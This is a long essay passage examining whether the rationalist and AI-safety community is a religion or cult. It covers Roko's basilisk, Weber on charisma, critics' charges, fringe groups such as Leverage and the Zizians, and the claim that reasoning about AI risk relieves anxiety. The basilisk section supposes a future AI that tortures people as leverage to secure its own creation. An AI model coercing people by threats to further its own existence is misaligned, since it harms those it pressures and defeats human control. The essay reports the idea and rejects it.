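Most LessWrong users who commented rejected the argument. Once the AI exists, punishing people for old decisions only wastes its resources. It could get any benefit of the threat by letting people believe it, without ever carrying it out. A person would also need very detailed knowledge of the AI's reasoning to be in the position of the copy in the puzzle, and Yudkowsky thinks that nobody on Earth has it. Someone who ignores all blackmail also gives a blackmailer no reason to try.

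Yudkowsky's response made the basilisk famous. He called Roko an idiot in a furious comment, deleted the post and banned further discussion. *Don't read this post* (Singler, 2016) reports that the ban came about four hours after the post and lasted more than five years. Yudkowsky later said that he had never believed Roko's version, but was shocked that Roko thought he had found an idea that would get its readers tortured and promptly published it. He also said he had worried that some variant might work, and admitted that he "very foolishly yelled" at Roko.

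The anthropologist Beth Singler treated the Roko's basilisk episode as a case of implicit religion, meaning commitments that take a religious form among people who do not call them religious. Her 2017 paper, *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, examines what the argument owes to older religious arguments and how the community reacted, leaving aside whether the argument works. The obvious precedent is Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that people should bet on God because the possible reward is infinite and believing requires little. The basilisk similarly weighs a terrible punishment against a bearable sacrifice, and its superintelligence watches, judges and wants things. Singler finds this significant because the community mocks religion and defines its skill at reasoning in opposition to it. In her reading, LessWrong was policing a border between the religious and the secular,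 and an argument structured like a sermon about hell had appeared on what was meant to be the secular side.

She is right that Roko's argument resembles Pascal's in structure, but Pascal wanted his readers to worship God, while Roko wanted his to make sure that nobody built the AI. The rationalist community also rejected Roko's argument. The episode is good evidence that religious patterns of argument can reappear among convinced atheists, but it does little to show that rationalists believe in a vengeful AI.

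People still disagree about how many readers the basilisk upset. Roko mentioned one person at Yudkowsky's institute who had suffered terrible nightmares. In his order closing the discussion, Yudkowsky wrote of "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* quotes a 2014 passage from the magazine Slate that described several users who had nightmares and had come close to breakdown. RationalWiki's article, *Roko's basilisk*, quotes Roko near the top as wishing he had never learned about any of these ideas. But the LessWrong writer Gwern reported that only a few users seemed to take the idea very seriously. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody had "actually been bitten by it", though he may have meant only that no AI had gained a reason to punish anyone, which would not rule out distress among readers.

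A RationalWiki editor later recalled getting emails from LessWrong readers who knew the basilisk was silly but could not stop worrying about it, and who could not discuss it on the site because of a ban. He started an article to answer them all at once, and the emails stopped. So some readers did suffer, at least one of them badly, and the ban probably made matters worse by hiding the replies to the argument. There is much less evidence that LessWrong users accepted the argument. According to Alignment Forum, the writers who repeat this claim offer no evidence except the ban.

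### Is Yudkowsky a prophet?

The ban raises a fair question about how much power one man had. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922), the German sociologist Max Weber gave the standard account of authority that rests on a person. He wrote that people may obey because the rules entitle someone to give orders, because tradition does, or because they are devoted to an individual they regard as exceptional. He called the third kind charismatic authority. It depends entirely on how followers see the leader, so Weber could put saints, war heroes and possible swindlers in the same class. Calling someone charismatic in this sense is not an insult and does not imply that the person is right or wrong.

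A charismatic leader claims a mission, and followers feel a duty to recognise it. The leader sets aside written rules and announces new obligations. Helpers join because the leader calls them, without ranks or formal training. They receive no salaries, and the group is supported by gifts. The leader has to keep proving that they have exceptional abilities. If they go for long without success, and above all if their followers do not benefit, their authority tends to disappear.

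Yudkowsky's claim to special insight fits the role of prophet fairly well. He says he has seen a danger to everyone alive that most of the experts building AI have missed, and he has devoted his life to averting it. Readers who accept his argument also take on new obligations, and some have changed careers or moved to Berkeley because of it. But most survey respondents do not fully count themselves part of the AI alignment community, and very few have signed up for cryonics, which Yudkowsky has long recommended.

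The Sequences resemble a religion's founding text in that members study and cite them as believers do scripture. But the Sequences teach rules for catching mistakes, which readers are supposed to be able to apply to the author's own claims. Weber treated reason and charisma as separate forces for change, and called charismatic authority irrational in the sense that no rules bind it. The Sequences are therefore an odd basis for that kind of authority.

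The movement's reliance on gifts also fits this view, but it is weak evidence because most charities rely on gifts. According to a legal complaint that Metz cites, the money for Lighthaven, which cost $16.5 million, came from Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, and from Sam Bankman-Fried, whose share was later returned under a court settlement.

The comparison fails on obedience. For Weber, authority means that a group will probably carry out a person's commands, and he explicitly excluded influence that comes from skill in discussion, which is the kind Yudkowsky mostly has. The basilisk ban was a command, but he could enforce it because he ran the website. Users still complained about it now and then, and outside the site it had the opposite of the effect he wanted. Many of his readers plainly do not obey him on the question he cares about most. He argues that any company that builds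 a superintelligence with present methods will kill everyone, and he wants that work stopped. Yet the guest list for the 2025 Solstice included numerous researchers from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who sang with him there, and many of them presumably returned to their jobs the following Monday.

Rivalries within the movement are another difficulty for this view. Weber wrote that when two charismatic leaders clash, only one can be in the right, and the other has done wrong and must atone. Yudkowsky's long dispute with Hanson has not ended that way. If the movement is a religion, it is at least an unusual one, since its best-loved writer, Scott Alexander, built up a rival blog without asking for anyone's approval and is on good terms with Yudkowsky, the founder.

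Yudkowsky helped to found an institute to bring about a safe superintelligence, and he now thinks that nobody can build one with the methods available. By Weber's rule that a charismatic leader must prove himself, a failure on that scale should have lost him his following, but he went on to write a bestseller. A critic can say that his authority survives any disappointment, as a prophet's sometimes does after a failed prophecy. A member can say that people were following the argument all along, and that rapid progress in AI has made it more pressing.

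Weber's account of what happens after a movement's charismatic beginning fits the rationalist movement much better. Weber argued that pure charisma exists only while a movement is starting. A few enthusiasts will live on gifts and devotion, but most followers need an income, a family life and a secure position, and the movement falls apart unless they can make a living from their calling. So it acquires offices, tests for recruits and rules for choosing leaders, a process Weber called routinisation. This can turn a movement towards tradition, as when a priesthood passes on its powers by ritual, or towards impersonal rules, as in a modern organisation.

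The rationalist movement now works like a modern organisation, with nonprofits, grants, salaries and training programmes, though it also has a few customs such as the Solstice. Most of its institutions would carry on if Yudkowsky retired. Researchers from companies such as Anthropic often choose the applicants for the training programme MATS, so a newcomer needs technical ability more than Yudkowsky's approval. When he became less involved in LessWrong, nobody looked for a successor, and Habryka's team later revived the site.

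### The charge today, and the replies

The people who now call the movement a religion or a cult do so for different reasons. Gareth Watkins focuses on motive, arguing in his New Statesman essay *The guru of the AI apocalypse* (2025) that Yudkowsky's real subject is death. He draws on the critic Frank Kermode's idea that people imagine the end of the world because they live in the middle of history and want it to have a shape, as a life or a novel does. On this view, an apocalypse gives meaning to deaths that would otherwise have none. Watkins quotes the eulogy Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 for his brother Yehuda, who died at 19. In it, Yudkowsky refused all comforting lies. Watkins also notes that Yudkowsky gave $1,800 to his own institute in Yehuda's memory.

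Watkins is perceptive about Yudkowsky's hatred of death, which Yudkowsky has never hidden. But bereavement cannot have started Yudkowsky's interest in superintelligence, which began at least eight years earlier. Watkins also says he cannot tell whether AI will kill everyone, so he offers a theory of why Yudkowsky believes it will but no view on whether he is right. To extend this theory from one man to the movement, Watkins has to call Alexander a "disciple", which is hard to reconcile with Alexander's independence.

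Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard who wrote a book on technology as a new religion, is concerned with the movement's consequences. He told Metz that, given the billions of dollars at stake and the "eccentric vision" behind them, the movement would not have to be much more "cult-y" to count as a cult. Fundamentalists, he said, get people to ignore present problems for the sake of "some fantastical future". He is unlikely to object to the religious form alone, because he trained as clergy for atheists and agnostics. His essay *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* extends the comparison to the whole technology industry, with its digital deities, moral codes and threats of damnation. His complaint about neglected problems is serious, but it depends on the disputed claim that the future danger is fantastical.

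Maréchal's essay for Tech Policy Press, *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (2026), is about power. Her "cult of AI" consists mainly of billionaires such as Elon Musk, who in her account believe that an all-knowing machine will solve humanity's problems and that they must build it as fast as possible, whatever the damage to democracy. She adopts Gebru and Torres's TESCREAL bundle, which includes rationalism. Her description may be fair to some technology investors, but it is nearly the opposite of the truth about the rationalists, since the best-known of them wants work on such a machine to stop.

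Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) reports Émile Torres's answer to that objection, which is that the "doomers" who fear AI and the "accelerationists" who want it sooner belong to one futuristic faith and disagree only about how it ends. But a shared belief about what a technology can do is not enough to make a shared religion. Both sides expect enormously powerful machines, and some of their members once went to the same parties. Generals and peace marchers also agreed about what nuclear weapons could do, and that agreement didn't give them a common religion.

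Metz's article drew the most direct reply from inside the community. In *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*, ZMD, a member who has also criticised the community in writing, asked Metz why he had written "near-religious concerns" instead of just "concerns", and why his audio commentary called the case for powerful AI an argument based on faith. Metz answered that nobody knows how to get from present systems to the ones the rationalists fear, and that readers need to know about this gap. ZMD agreed that the gap exists but said that an uncertain argument is not a leap of faith. He pointed to METR's finding that the length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. Metz replied that trends sometimes stop.

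ZMD has the stronger argument in this exchange. People who give a probability and point to measurements that could count against them are not relying on faith, even if they turn out to be wrong. He also cited Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind current AI, who by his own reckoning puts the risk above 50%. Hinton formed that judgement outside the movement, so it is worth more than another from within it. Metz fairly replied that many of Hinton's own students disagree with him, but that is a dispute among experts rather than between experts and believers.

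One commenter on the interview partly defended the phrase "near-religious". To the newspaper's many religious readers, it need not mean irrational. It can mean that the danger is vast, that fighting it is a duty, and that a community has formed around the task. All of that is true of the rationalists who work on AI. Another commenter objected that Metz's method could make any group of people with similar ideas look like a cult.

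Yudkowsky had considered the charge before LessWrong existed. In "Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult", an essay of December 2007 that became part of the Sequences, he argued that any group with an unusual goal will drift towards cultishness unless its members keep working against it. He thought neither a good cause nor a belief in reason protects them, because the drift comes from ordinary habits such as admiring one's own side and resenting its critics. In "Cultish Countercultishness", from the same month, he complained that people call a group a cult when its ideas are merely strange, then ask it for reassurance, which is useless because a real cult would give it too. The essays show that he saw the risk, but less than three years later he shut down a discussion in capital letters.

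Some object that nearly any committed movement fits the pattern, and they are largely right. Environmentalists have *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson, Earth Day and a catastrophe to prevent, yet most people would not call environmentalism a religion. Text, story and ritual are therefore poor tests. A more useful test is what happens to members who say that the founder is wrong. In the rationalist movement at large, they publish their objections on his old website, build audiences of their own, or take jobs at the companies he denounces. Members of small groups at its edge, such as Leverage Research and the Zizians, may have had much less freedom to disagree.

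## High-control groups at the community's edge

A high-control group governs much of its members' thought, relationships and daily life. The term is an alternative to "cult", a word so disputed that arguments over it tend to displace discussion of what happened. Several groups around the rationalist community have been called cults or high-control groups, and critics cite them as proof that the movement produces gurus. Read (2025), in *The Zizians and the Rationalist death cults*, called rationalism a "breeding ground" for such groups.

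The most detailed explanation comes from Ozy Brennan, a member of the community, in an essay published in Asterisk in August 2025. Brennan interviewed ten people who had been associated with these groups and talked to others who remembered the community's early days. The interviewees included Brennan's exes, former clients and the father of Brennan's child's best friend. Those ties gave Brennan unusual access, but a friend's story is also harder to doubt than a stranger's. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs. Some seem to have done no harm, and Brennan does not name these, to protect their privacy. Most of the public argument is about three of the others.

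### Leverage Research

Leverage Research was an independent organisation that tried to develop a complete theory of psychology. Its "Connection Theory" was supposed to explain how a person's goals, beliefs and other mental processes fit together. Researchers drew charts of one another's minds and practised "belief reporting", which meant forming a firm intention to tell the truth and then saying what they "really" believed. According to Brennan, someone who reported not loving their partner might end the relationship over what was only a passing irritation.

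When Connection Theory turned out to be incomplete, the researchers moved on to bodywork and other alternative practices. They came to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions and other signals that nobody consciously notices. They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor. Over time, many of them decided that the occult was a real way to manipulate the subconscious. Eventually, colleagues had to work around one another's beliefs about demons to settle whose turn it was to buy groceries, and rival factions used rituals against each other.

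Much of this became public in October 2021, when Zoe Curzi, a former member, published an account of her time at Leverage. She described supervisors who also acted as something like therapists, a growing fear of demons, pressure to keep quiet after the organisation broke up in 2019, and distress that lasted long after she left. Leverage's founder, Geoff Anders, responded with a public letter expressing sympathy for people who had had bad experiences. Another former member, who writes as Cathleen, later published a long defence of the project as difficult but worth attempting.

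Brennan's interviewees also remembered Leverage very differently. It consisted of many small research groups, and some stayed basically normal to the end. Others fell into cycles of abuse. In Brennan's account, everyone in those groups was both a victim and a perpetrator. A trainer who had broken someone down in a six-hour session might lie awake with panic attacks from sessions she had undergone herself. The interviewees were clear that no single person was to blame.

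### Black Lotus

Black Lotus was a camp at Burning Man, the annual festival in the Nevada desert. Its leader, Brent Dill, drew partly on the roleplaying game *Mage: The Ascension* to build a system of ideas that was meant to help members cut through social convention and take control of their lives. Because Dill supposedly understood the system best, he gained a great deal of control over them.

Brennan calls Dill an alleged rapist and reports complaints of sexual boundary violations and coerced drug use. The essay includes no reply from Dill. One interviewee thought Dill's teaching had done more harm than the alleged sexual violations or drug coercion. He taught that people are selfish and constantly deceive themselves and others, and whenever an outsider was popular or respected, he would find or invent a way that person exploited someone weaker. The interviewee took a long time to trust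 people again.

But another former member had been stuck in a dead-end job when Dill put him in charge of building the camp. He ran a team of a dozen people for sixteen hours a day, and he was good at it. He did not deny the abuse, but he wanted Brennan to know that Black Lotus was not all bad. His story helps explain why people stay in such groups.

### The Zizians

Outsiders named the Zizians after Ziz LaSota, a blogger whom reporters describe as their alleged leader. The Zizians do not use the name themselves, and they dispute that they have a leader or are even a group. They are vegan anarchists who believe that the two halves of a person's brain can have different genders and conflicting interests.

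Reporters link the group to six violent deaths. In 2022, members allegedly attacked their California landlord, Curtis Lind, and one of the group died in the incident. On New Year's Eve that year, someone shot and killed Richard and Rita Zajko, the parents of group member Michelle Zajko, in their Pennsylvania home. In January 2025, someone stabbed Lind to death. Three days later, a shootout during a traffic stop in Vermont killed border agent David Maland and Felix Bauckholt, who was travelling with another member, Teresa Youngblut.

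Reports on these cases up to November 2026 record charges but no conviction for any of the deaths. Youngblut could face the death penalty if a jury convicts her of killing Maland. A hearing on 28 September was the first in more than a year, and the judge, unhappy with how slowly the two sides were sharing evidence, set another for 23 November (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*). Youngblut's lawyer says there are reasons to question the accuracy of the police accounts (Keays, 2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*). He had by then been waiting 18 months for the government's evidence (Vermont Business Magazine, 2026, *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence*).

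In June 2026, a Pennsylvania prosecutor charged Michelle Zajko with conspiracy and two counts of first-degree murder. He said he was very certain that she was in the house and arranged the deaths, but he did not know who had helped her (Keays, 2026, *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged*). He also said there was no "smoking gun" (Barmann, 2026, *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been Charged*). Zajko had denied the killings in a letter to the media the year before. She also faces federal gun charges for allegedly buying the firearms that Youngblut and Bauckholt carried, according to NH Journal.

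In California, prosecutors have charged Maximilian Snyder with killing Lind, who was due to testify against the people accused of the earlier attack. Two of those people were still awaiting trial in January 2026 (Ramer, 2026, *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense*). The following month, Newsday counted seven members in jail in three states, none of whom had stood trial. One of them then left a Maryland jail on bail (Scolforo and Whittle, 2026, *‘Zizian’ cult member marked by beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity*).

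LaSota will represent herself in a federal gun prosecution in Maryland (Fenton, 2026, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent herself in Maryland federal prosecution*). Police consider her a person of interest in the Zajko killings, but as of March 2026 she had not been charged with them, according to NH Journal.

Brennan thinks the violence followed from what the Zizians believed, above all from an obscure version of decision theory in which a person should always escalate when threatened. The reasoning resembles the advice about ignoring blackmail in the dispute over Roko's basilisk. If someone would lose 10 by giving in to a threat and 100 by fighting back, giving in is better once the threat has been made. But if everybody knew in advance that this person would always fight, nobody would bother to threaten them, and they would lose nothing. The rule works only if other people know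 about it and let it change what they do. A border agent who stops a car knows nothing of the driver's decision theory and can't be deterred by it, so a driver who follows the rule loses the full 100.

Brennan's evidence for this explanation is thin. The Zizians have no former members to interview, and members tend to cut themselves off from old friends. Brennan admits that anything said about the group's inner life is speculative, yet calls the evidence about its motives unequivocal. Members did argue for their decision theory for years before the violence. But Brennan presents the attack on the landlord and the shootout as acts the Zizians committed for this reason, and the courts have not yet settled whether they committed them.

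Snyder is Brennan's main example of someone who acted on the ideas without anyone controlling him, because he seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. But NH Journal reports that he and another member, Youngblut, went to the same high school and once took out a marriage licence.

### How Brennan explains the groups

Brennan's explanation begins with the Sequences, which give the impression that someone has worked out an art of thinking better, and that people who learn it can solve their problems and join the small elite that will shape humanity's future. Brennan says this is not true. Newcomers who believe it arrive hoping for a trustworthy authority who will improve their minds and give them a part in saving the world. Instead they find ordinary people whose techniques are mostly available from an introductory statistics course and a good therapy workbook. Some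 of the disappointed keep looking for someone who can deliver what the Sequences seemed to offer.

The promise appeals most to people who badly need their lives to change. Most members of the dysfunctional groups were in a precarious position. Many were mentally ill, traumatised, unemployed or barely able to afford housing in one of the most expensive parts of the United States. Transgender people were especially likely to join, often because their families had cut them off. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many people from such groups, told Brennan that the same organisation could be good for one member and terrible for another. One important factor was whether the member felt secure enough to push back or leave.

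But vulnerability does not explain everything. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and out of work when he joined Benton House, the first rationalist group house. He got out of bed in the morning by telling himself that the whole future depended on his learning to program. He did learn, got a job and became less depressed. Brennan concludes that the outcome depended on what the people around him did with his idealism.

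Rationalists also admire two habits that can be dangerous in combination. One is "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on everything a belief implies. The other is "agency", which means pursuing a goal even when that requires unusual behaviour or breaking rules. Most people who reach an absurd conclusion ignore it, which protects them from their own bad arguments. Someone who has trained themselves out of this is more likely to act on a bad argument.

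Many rely entirely on other people's arguments. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew both Zizians and people at Leverage, told Brennan that rationalists learn to distrust mainstream experts and conclude that they should work things out for themselves, which some of them cannot do well. So they look for somebody who seems to have thought harder. "They do outsource their thinking to others," she said, "but not to the typical authorities."

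When Brennan asked people what they had done all day, those from the dysfunctional groups described endless talk about psychology and about each other. One recalled tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip signalled an intention to let one's comrades down. People from the healthier groups had learned to drive, written blog posts, helped someone immigrate and scrambled thirty eggs in a wok. Inside Leverage, too, a team working on a cryptocurrency did better than the teams that spent their days examining one another's minds. The cryptocurrency team could check whether its product worked, which is much easier than disproving a theory about a housemate's hidden motives.

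The belief that AI may soon end the world raises the stakes of all this. Few people have the skills to work on AI safety, and those who lack them may blame their own depression, trauma or procrastination. They then see fixing their minds as a way to help prevent extinction, and no amount of time spent on it seems too much. According to Brennan, Dill used a similar argument to convince some people that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed, so caring for him was the most useful thing they could do. An interviewee familiar with the Zizians said that a story in which every action matters is empowering, but also makes people obsess over whether they are bad. Such a story can also make a gunfight with the police feel no more serious than an argument about the dishes.

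Isolation cuts members off from people who might object. When a follower complained about Dill, he asked several others for their opinion, and if only one took his side, he sent that person to talk to the complainer. At Leverage the isolation was largely an unintended result of good intentions. The organisation provided meals, housing, transport and help in a crisis, and researchers also dated and socialised with one another, so some were helpless when they left. The research groups kept their work secret from each other, so the healthier ones could not check the rest. Disapproval from other rationalists made the isolation worse, because Leverage staff who had to defend their employer at every party began going to fewer of them.

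Each part of this account is plausible, and the comparison with Benton House makes it stronger than a list of failures would be. The weakest part is the claim that long conversations contribute to the trouble. A group that is falling apart has more to talk about, so ten-hour arguments may be as much a symptom as a cause, and ten people looking back cannot reliably say which came first. Either way, it would be sensible to follow Brennan's advice to keep work, housing and therapy separate, have friends who are not rationalists, and distrust any long chain of reasoning that ends in permission to hurt someone.

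### Taylor's account of MIRI and CFAR

These groups were all at the edge of the community, but Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, thought its central institutions had some of the same problems. Days after Curzi's account appeared, she published her own on LessWrong and argued that much of what people found disturbing about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR. She described secrecy about research, a belief among colleagues that they might save or destroy the world, and work that involved imagining extreme suffering caused by AI. In 2017 she had a psychotic episode in which she believed she was evil and had done terrible damage to the world. She thought her surroundings had shaped these beliefs but were not the only cause of the episode.

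Her post started a very long argument in the comments. People who had worked at the two organisations said their experience had been different, and some thought the comparison with Leverage was unfair. Scott Alexander put much of the blame on a circle of friends outside MIRI that Taylor had been close to, and Taylor disputed this. Readers cannot settle the matter from the thread, because psychosis usually has several causes and both Taylor and her critics were reconstructing events from years earlier. Her account is still important as first-hand testimony from near the centre of the movement.

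In March 2023, Ellen Huet brought Taylor's story to a much wider audience in Bloomberg Businessweek. She also reported allegations by several women of sexual harassment and abuse in the Bay Area community, and quoted people who found the scene cult-like. Some members replied that organisers had already banned some of the accused men from events. That answers only part of the complaint, because a ban doesn't help anyone harmed before it. The allegations are evidence of misconduct and of how poorly the community protected women. They are weaker evidence of high control, because harassment also happens in loosely organised scenes where nobody controls anyone's daily life.

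Brennan's later judgement of CFAR falls between Taylor's and that of her critics. CFAR used to blur the line between designing lessons, managing staff and giving therapy, but it does not seem to have come close to what happened at Leverage. It mostly tried its techniques on outside volunteers, for about an hour each, and dropped the ones that did not seem to help.

### From the groups to the movement

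Nobody has counted the people who passed through these groups. If each of Brennan's half a dozen had 20 members, the total would be 120, which is about 4% of the 3,083 people who answered the community's largest survey, in 2016, and about a quarter of the number who attended the Berkeley Solstice in December 2025. The Solstice figure exaggerates the share, because the groups came and went over many years and the Solstice was a single evening. But a newcomer to Berkeley faces a higher risk than the survey figure suggests, since most of the people who took the survey never lived near such a group. The danger is negligible for someone who reads LessWrong at home and greater for someone who moves to the Bay Area with no job, no savings and a strong wish to save the world.

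The six deaths are linked to one small group whose members knew each other, so they count more like one event than six and do not help much with estimating a rate.

It is also unclear what rate of such groups would be surprising. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, but that their dysfunction is more interesting. A murder linked to decision theory attracts journalists from far away, while abuse at a meditation centre may get only brief local coverage. Other intense movements have also had violent offshoots. The American student left of the 1960s produced the Weather Underground, which planted bombs, though the great majority of student protesters never hurt anyone. Brennan notes that many Bay Area groups with no link to rationalism also became obsessed with their members' inner lives.

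A fair comparison would follow every rationalist group house and small organisation founded in Berkeley over some period, along with the political collectives and spiritual communities founded nearby in the same period. No one has done this, so we can only guess whether rationalism produces more high-control groups than similar movements do.

The groups' poor relations with the mainstream community are another reason not to treat them as typical of it. The Zizians broke with it in anger, and in 2019 police arrested LaSota and three others at a protest against a CFAR event. Many rationalists disapproved of Leverage well before it collapsed. But the Zizians kept some of the community's ideas. Their decision theory is a distorted version of one that Yudkowsky proposed, and they took from the wider community the conviction that a person should act on an argument however strange its conclusion.

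Of the three groups, only Black Lotus clearly had a guru. Brennan's interviewees attributed Leverage's problems largely to the people in it, and the Zizians deny having a leader. Yudkowsky ran none of the groups, and Brennan thinks he has little interest in running one. The cases show that people who have learned to distrust experts, and who know a great deal about bias, can still trust the wrong friend, trainer or blogger. They don't show how many members hand over their judgement in this way, because nobody interviewed the people to whom nothing happened. Blume, whose story might easily have ended badly, now works as a programmer and gives money to AI safety and global health charities, which Brennan says is a common rationalist career.

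## The claim that its reasoning relieves anxiety by giving a sense of control

The coping claim holds that some rationalists reason as they do, or keep their attention on extinction, partly because this relieves anxiety or gives them a sense of control. It starts from observations like that of Mike Blume, who was helped by believing that the whole future depended on his learning to program, whether or not that was true.

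A belief can relieve distress without being pleasant, so a person could find comfort in the idea that everybody is about to die. A patient who has had unexplained pain for months may feel better after a diagnosis, even a bad one, because the guessing is over and there is something to do.

The strongest form of the claim requires only that people repeat whatever relieves a bad feeling, usually without noticing why. If an hour with the arguments about AI leaves someone calmer, they will probably return to those arguments the next day. They may also become less patient with objections, which now threaten something that calms them. This could happen even if AI is dangerous and the person's arguments are good, and it would leave them more certain than the arguments justify. The Sequences count such overconfidence as an error even when the conclusion is true.

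Critics often conflate four explanations for the relief. It could come from the method, if putting numbers on a fear makes uncertainty bearable. It could come from certainty, if a definite forecast of doom is easier to live with than not knowing what will happen. It could come from displacement, if fear of AI stands in for an older distress that is harder to face. Or it could come from the mission, if helping to save humanity makes a person's life matter even though it will end. The explanations differ on who should feel better and when, so evidence for one can be evidence against another.

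### Relief from the method

The community openly teaches ways of handling fear. In "Leave a Line of Retreat", a 2008 essay from the Sequences, Yudkowsky advises people who are afraid that a belief is false to imagine in detail a world where it is false and work out how they would live there. They can do this before deciding whether the belief is actually false. Once they know they could cope, fear has less influence on the decision. Members also quote lines by the psychologist Eugene Gendlin that end, "People can stand what is true, for they are already enduring it."

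CFAR teaches an exercise called Murphyjitsu. Participants take a plan, imagine that some months have passed and the plan has failed, and ask themselves how surprised they are. If they are not very surprised, they name the most likely cause, change the plan and repeat the exercise until failure would surprise them. Anxious people often imagine their plans failing anyway, and the exercise gives them a point at which to stop.

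Probabilities might help in a similar way. Suppose a woman lies awake worrying about AI. She estimates an 80% chance that companies will build machines far more capable than people in her lifetime, a 40% chance that such machines would have dangerous goals, and a 50% chance that nobody could stop them if they did. Multiplying the three gives 16%, which is still worrying, but she can now look for evidence about each estimate and ignore alarming news that affects none of them. Her sense of control is partly an illusion, since the danger hasn't changed, but it is also partly justified, because she has learned which facts would change her mind.

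A number can also give a sense of control without the knowledge to support it. The LessWrong essay *Varieties of doom* is by someone who used to give a p(doom) of 12%, although the figure matched no specific belief. If it reassured anybody, it did so despite containing very little information. The essay also describes how people use p(doom) to attack opponents in arguments. They ask for a number, laugh if it is too low, and if it is even 5%, demand to know how the opponent can justify gambling with everyone's lives. A rationalist who names a figure may only be trying to pass this test, so the popularity of p(doom) is poor evidence that it calms people.

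Members' accounts differ on whether the reasoning relieves anxiety. One LessWrong user worried that not being frightened enough might mean their belief in AI risk was insincere, and tried to picture the catastrophe to find out. The user felt a calm, meditative sadness, much as "Leave a Line of Retreat" would lead a reader to expect. Anna Salamon, one of CFAR's founders, saw very different reactions in the few hundred people she talked with over 12 years as they were coming to take superhuman AI seriously. She guessed that this change was often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion. Some could no longer buy a hot cocoa without wondering whether they ought to spend the money on something important. Others sat on a beach with friends because rest was on their to-do list. A method that can weigh any choice against any other can spread anxiety instead of containing it, because no choice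 is exempt. Salamon spoke mostly with people in the middle of the change, though, so her conversations give little evidence of how they felt years later.

If the method of reasoning itself relieves anxiety, it should do so whatever the subject or the answer. The same people should feel better after estimating the health risk from a lump or the financial risk of a mortgage, and someone with a p(doom) of 2% should be at least as relieved as someone with a p(doom) of 60%. None of the other ideas implies this. Relief from the method also cannot explain why anyone believes AI is dangerous, because someone who is relieved by making an estimate has no reason to prefer a high one. Critics who think the fear of extinction is itself a comfort need a different explanation.

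### Relief from certainty

Beth Singler, the anthropologist who studied Roko's basilisk, suggested an approach she calls an "anthropology of anxiety" in a 2019 article in Zygon, a journal of religion and science. The researcher looks for incidents of fear, describes the forms the fear takes, and uses wider knowledge of human cultures to explain them. For example, a child's fear of water has a particular meaning in a Druze family that believes in reincarnation, because the child may say he drowned in an earlier life.

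Singler compared two groups. One was the attendees of a two-day transhumanist conference at a British university, run by a student-founded philosophical society. About 60 people came, four men for every woman, and she joined a discussion group for newcomers. The speakers hoped technology would end suffering and death. One wanted to alter people so they would be happier from birth, and argued that this would make them more active and inclined to explore. Singler calls this "existential hope", and she thinks anxiety underlies it too, because people who long for a different future are unhappy with the present.

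Her other group was LessWrong, where she mostly read without posting. She took it as a case of "existential despair", and her main example was the distress over Roko's basilisk. She also looked at Twitter, where people responded to a 2018 video of a robot leaping over obstacles by posting short expressions of fear, jokes and references to the Terminator films. LessWrong users wrote at much greater length and argued philosophically, but she found fear there too. The same event could prompt both moods, as when the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol during the conference. Someone who had watched the match wrote online, "NOW I'm scared", while a speaker at the conference was pleased to have won a bet about when this would happen.

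To explain the fear, Singler adapts the anthropologist Mary Douglas's idea that dirt is "matter out of place", like garden soil on a carpet. Singler suggests that AI frightens people because it is "mind out of place", a mind where they don't expect one. Roko's imagined AI is an extreme case, since it seems to influence people now although it does not yet exist. In her conclusion, she adds that feeling able to tell where AI is heading "can be reassuring, even when the result is existential despair". She compares this to a conspiracy theory, which at least explains events as the work of a hidden master.

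Almost none of her evidence measures reassurance. She did not ask LessWrong users whether a forecast had made them calmer, and she did not follow anyone over time. She read without posting, so she saw only what people chose to write, and people who feel reassured seldom say so. The basilisk is an especially awkward example because it frightened some readers enough to give them nightmares.

"Mind out of place" also explains fear rather than comfort, and it fits the robot video better than the rationalists. Their argument does not depend on AI being eerie, and it would apply equally to a dull program in a data centre that pursued the wrong goal very competently. If people mainly feared misplaced minds, the fear should also fade as they get used to talking to chatbots.

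The idea that certainty reassures people is plausible even without Singler's evidence. Compensatory control theory, which holds that people who feel they lack control turn to beliefs that present the world as ordered, would give a reason for it. But if uncertainty causes the distress, someone who puts the chance of doom at 99.5%, as Yudkowsky has if anyone builds superintelligence, should be more at ease than someone who puts it at 12%, although the first person thinks the danger is eight times as great. One simple measure of someone's uncertainty about a yes-or-no question is the probability they give to "yes" multiplied by the probability they give to "no". This is highest at 50%, where it is 0.25, and falls to about 0.11 at 12% and about 0.005 at 99.5%. By this measure, anyone 99.5% sure that AI is harmless should be just as comfortable as someone equally sure of doom, and a person whose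 estimate of doom falls from 95% to 60% should feel worse, even though this is good news.

The prediction that certainty brings relief had a rough test in 2022. On 1 April, Yudkowsky published a post arguing that humanity would almost certainly fail and should try to die with dignity. The date left some readers unsure how seriously to take it. Those who trusted him now had a much more certain view of the future, so they should have felt some relief. LessWrong users described panic instead. One reader of his longer list of reasons for expecting failure spent nearly a year burned out and weeping at night. That person later reported that the terror had lost its hold, although they still thought such arguments were accurate. The forecast was much the same in both periods, so it cannot have produced the calm by itself. This is only weak evidence against the idea that certainty is comforting, because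 panic gets more comments than quiet relief does. A defender of the idea could reply that relief takes time, but would then have to say how long.

The community's training also discourages certainty, and someone who gives a p(doom) of 30% has chosen to leave the question open. The relief of feeling certain could therefore explain why some people are drawn to forecasts near 100%, or to complete confidence that AI will be fine, but it explains little about the people in between.

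### Relief from displacement

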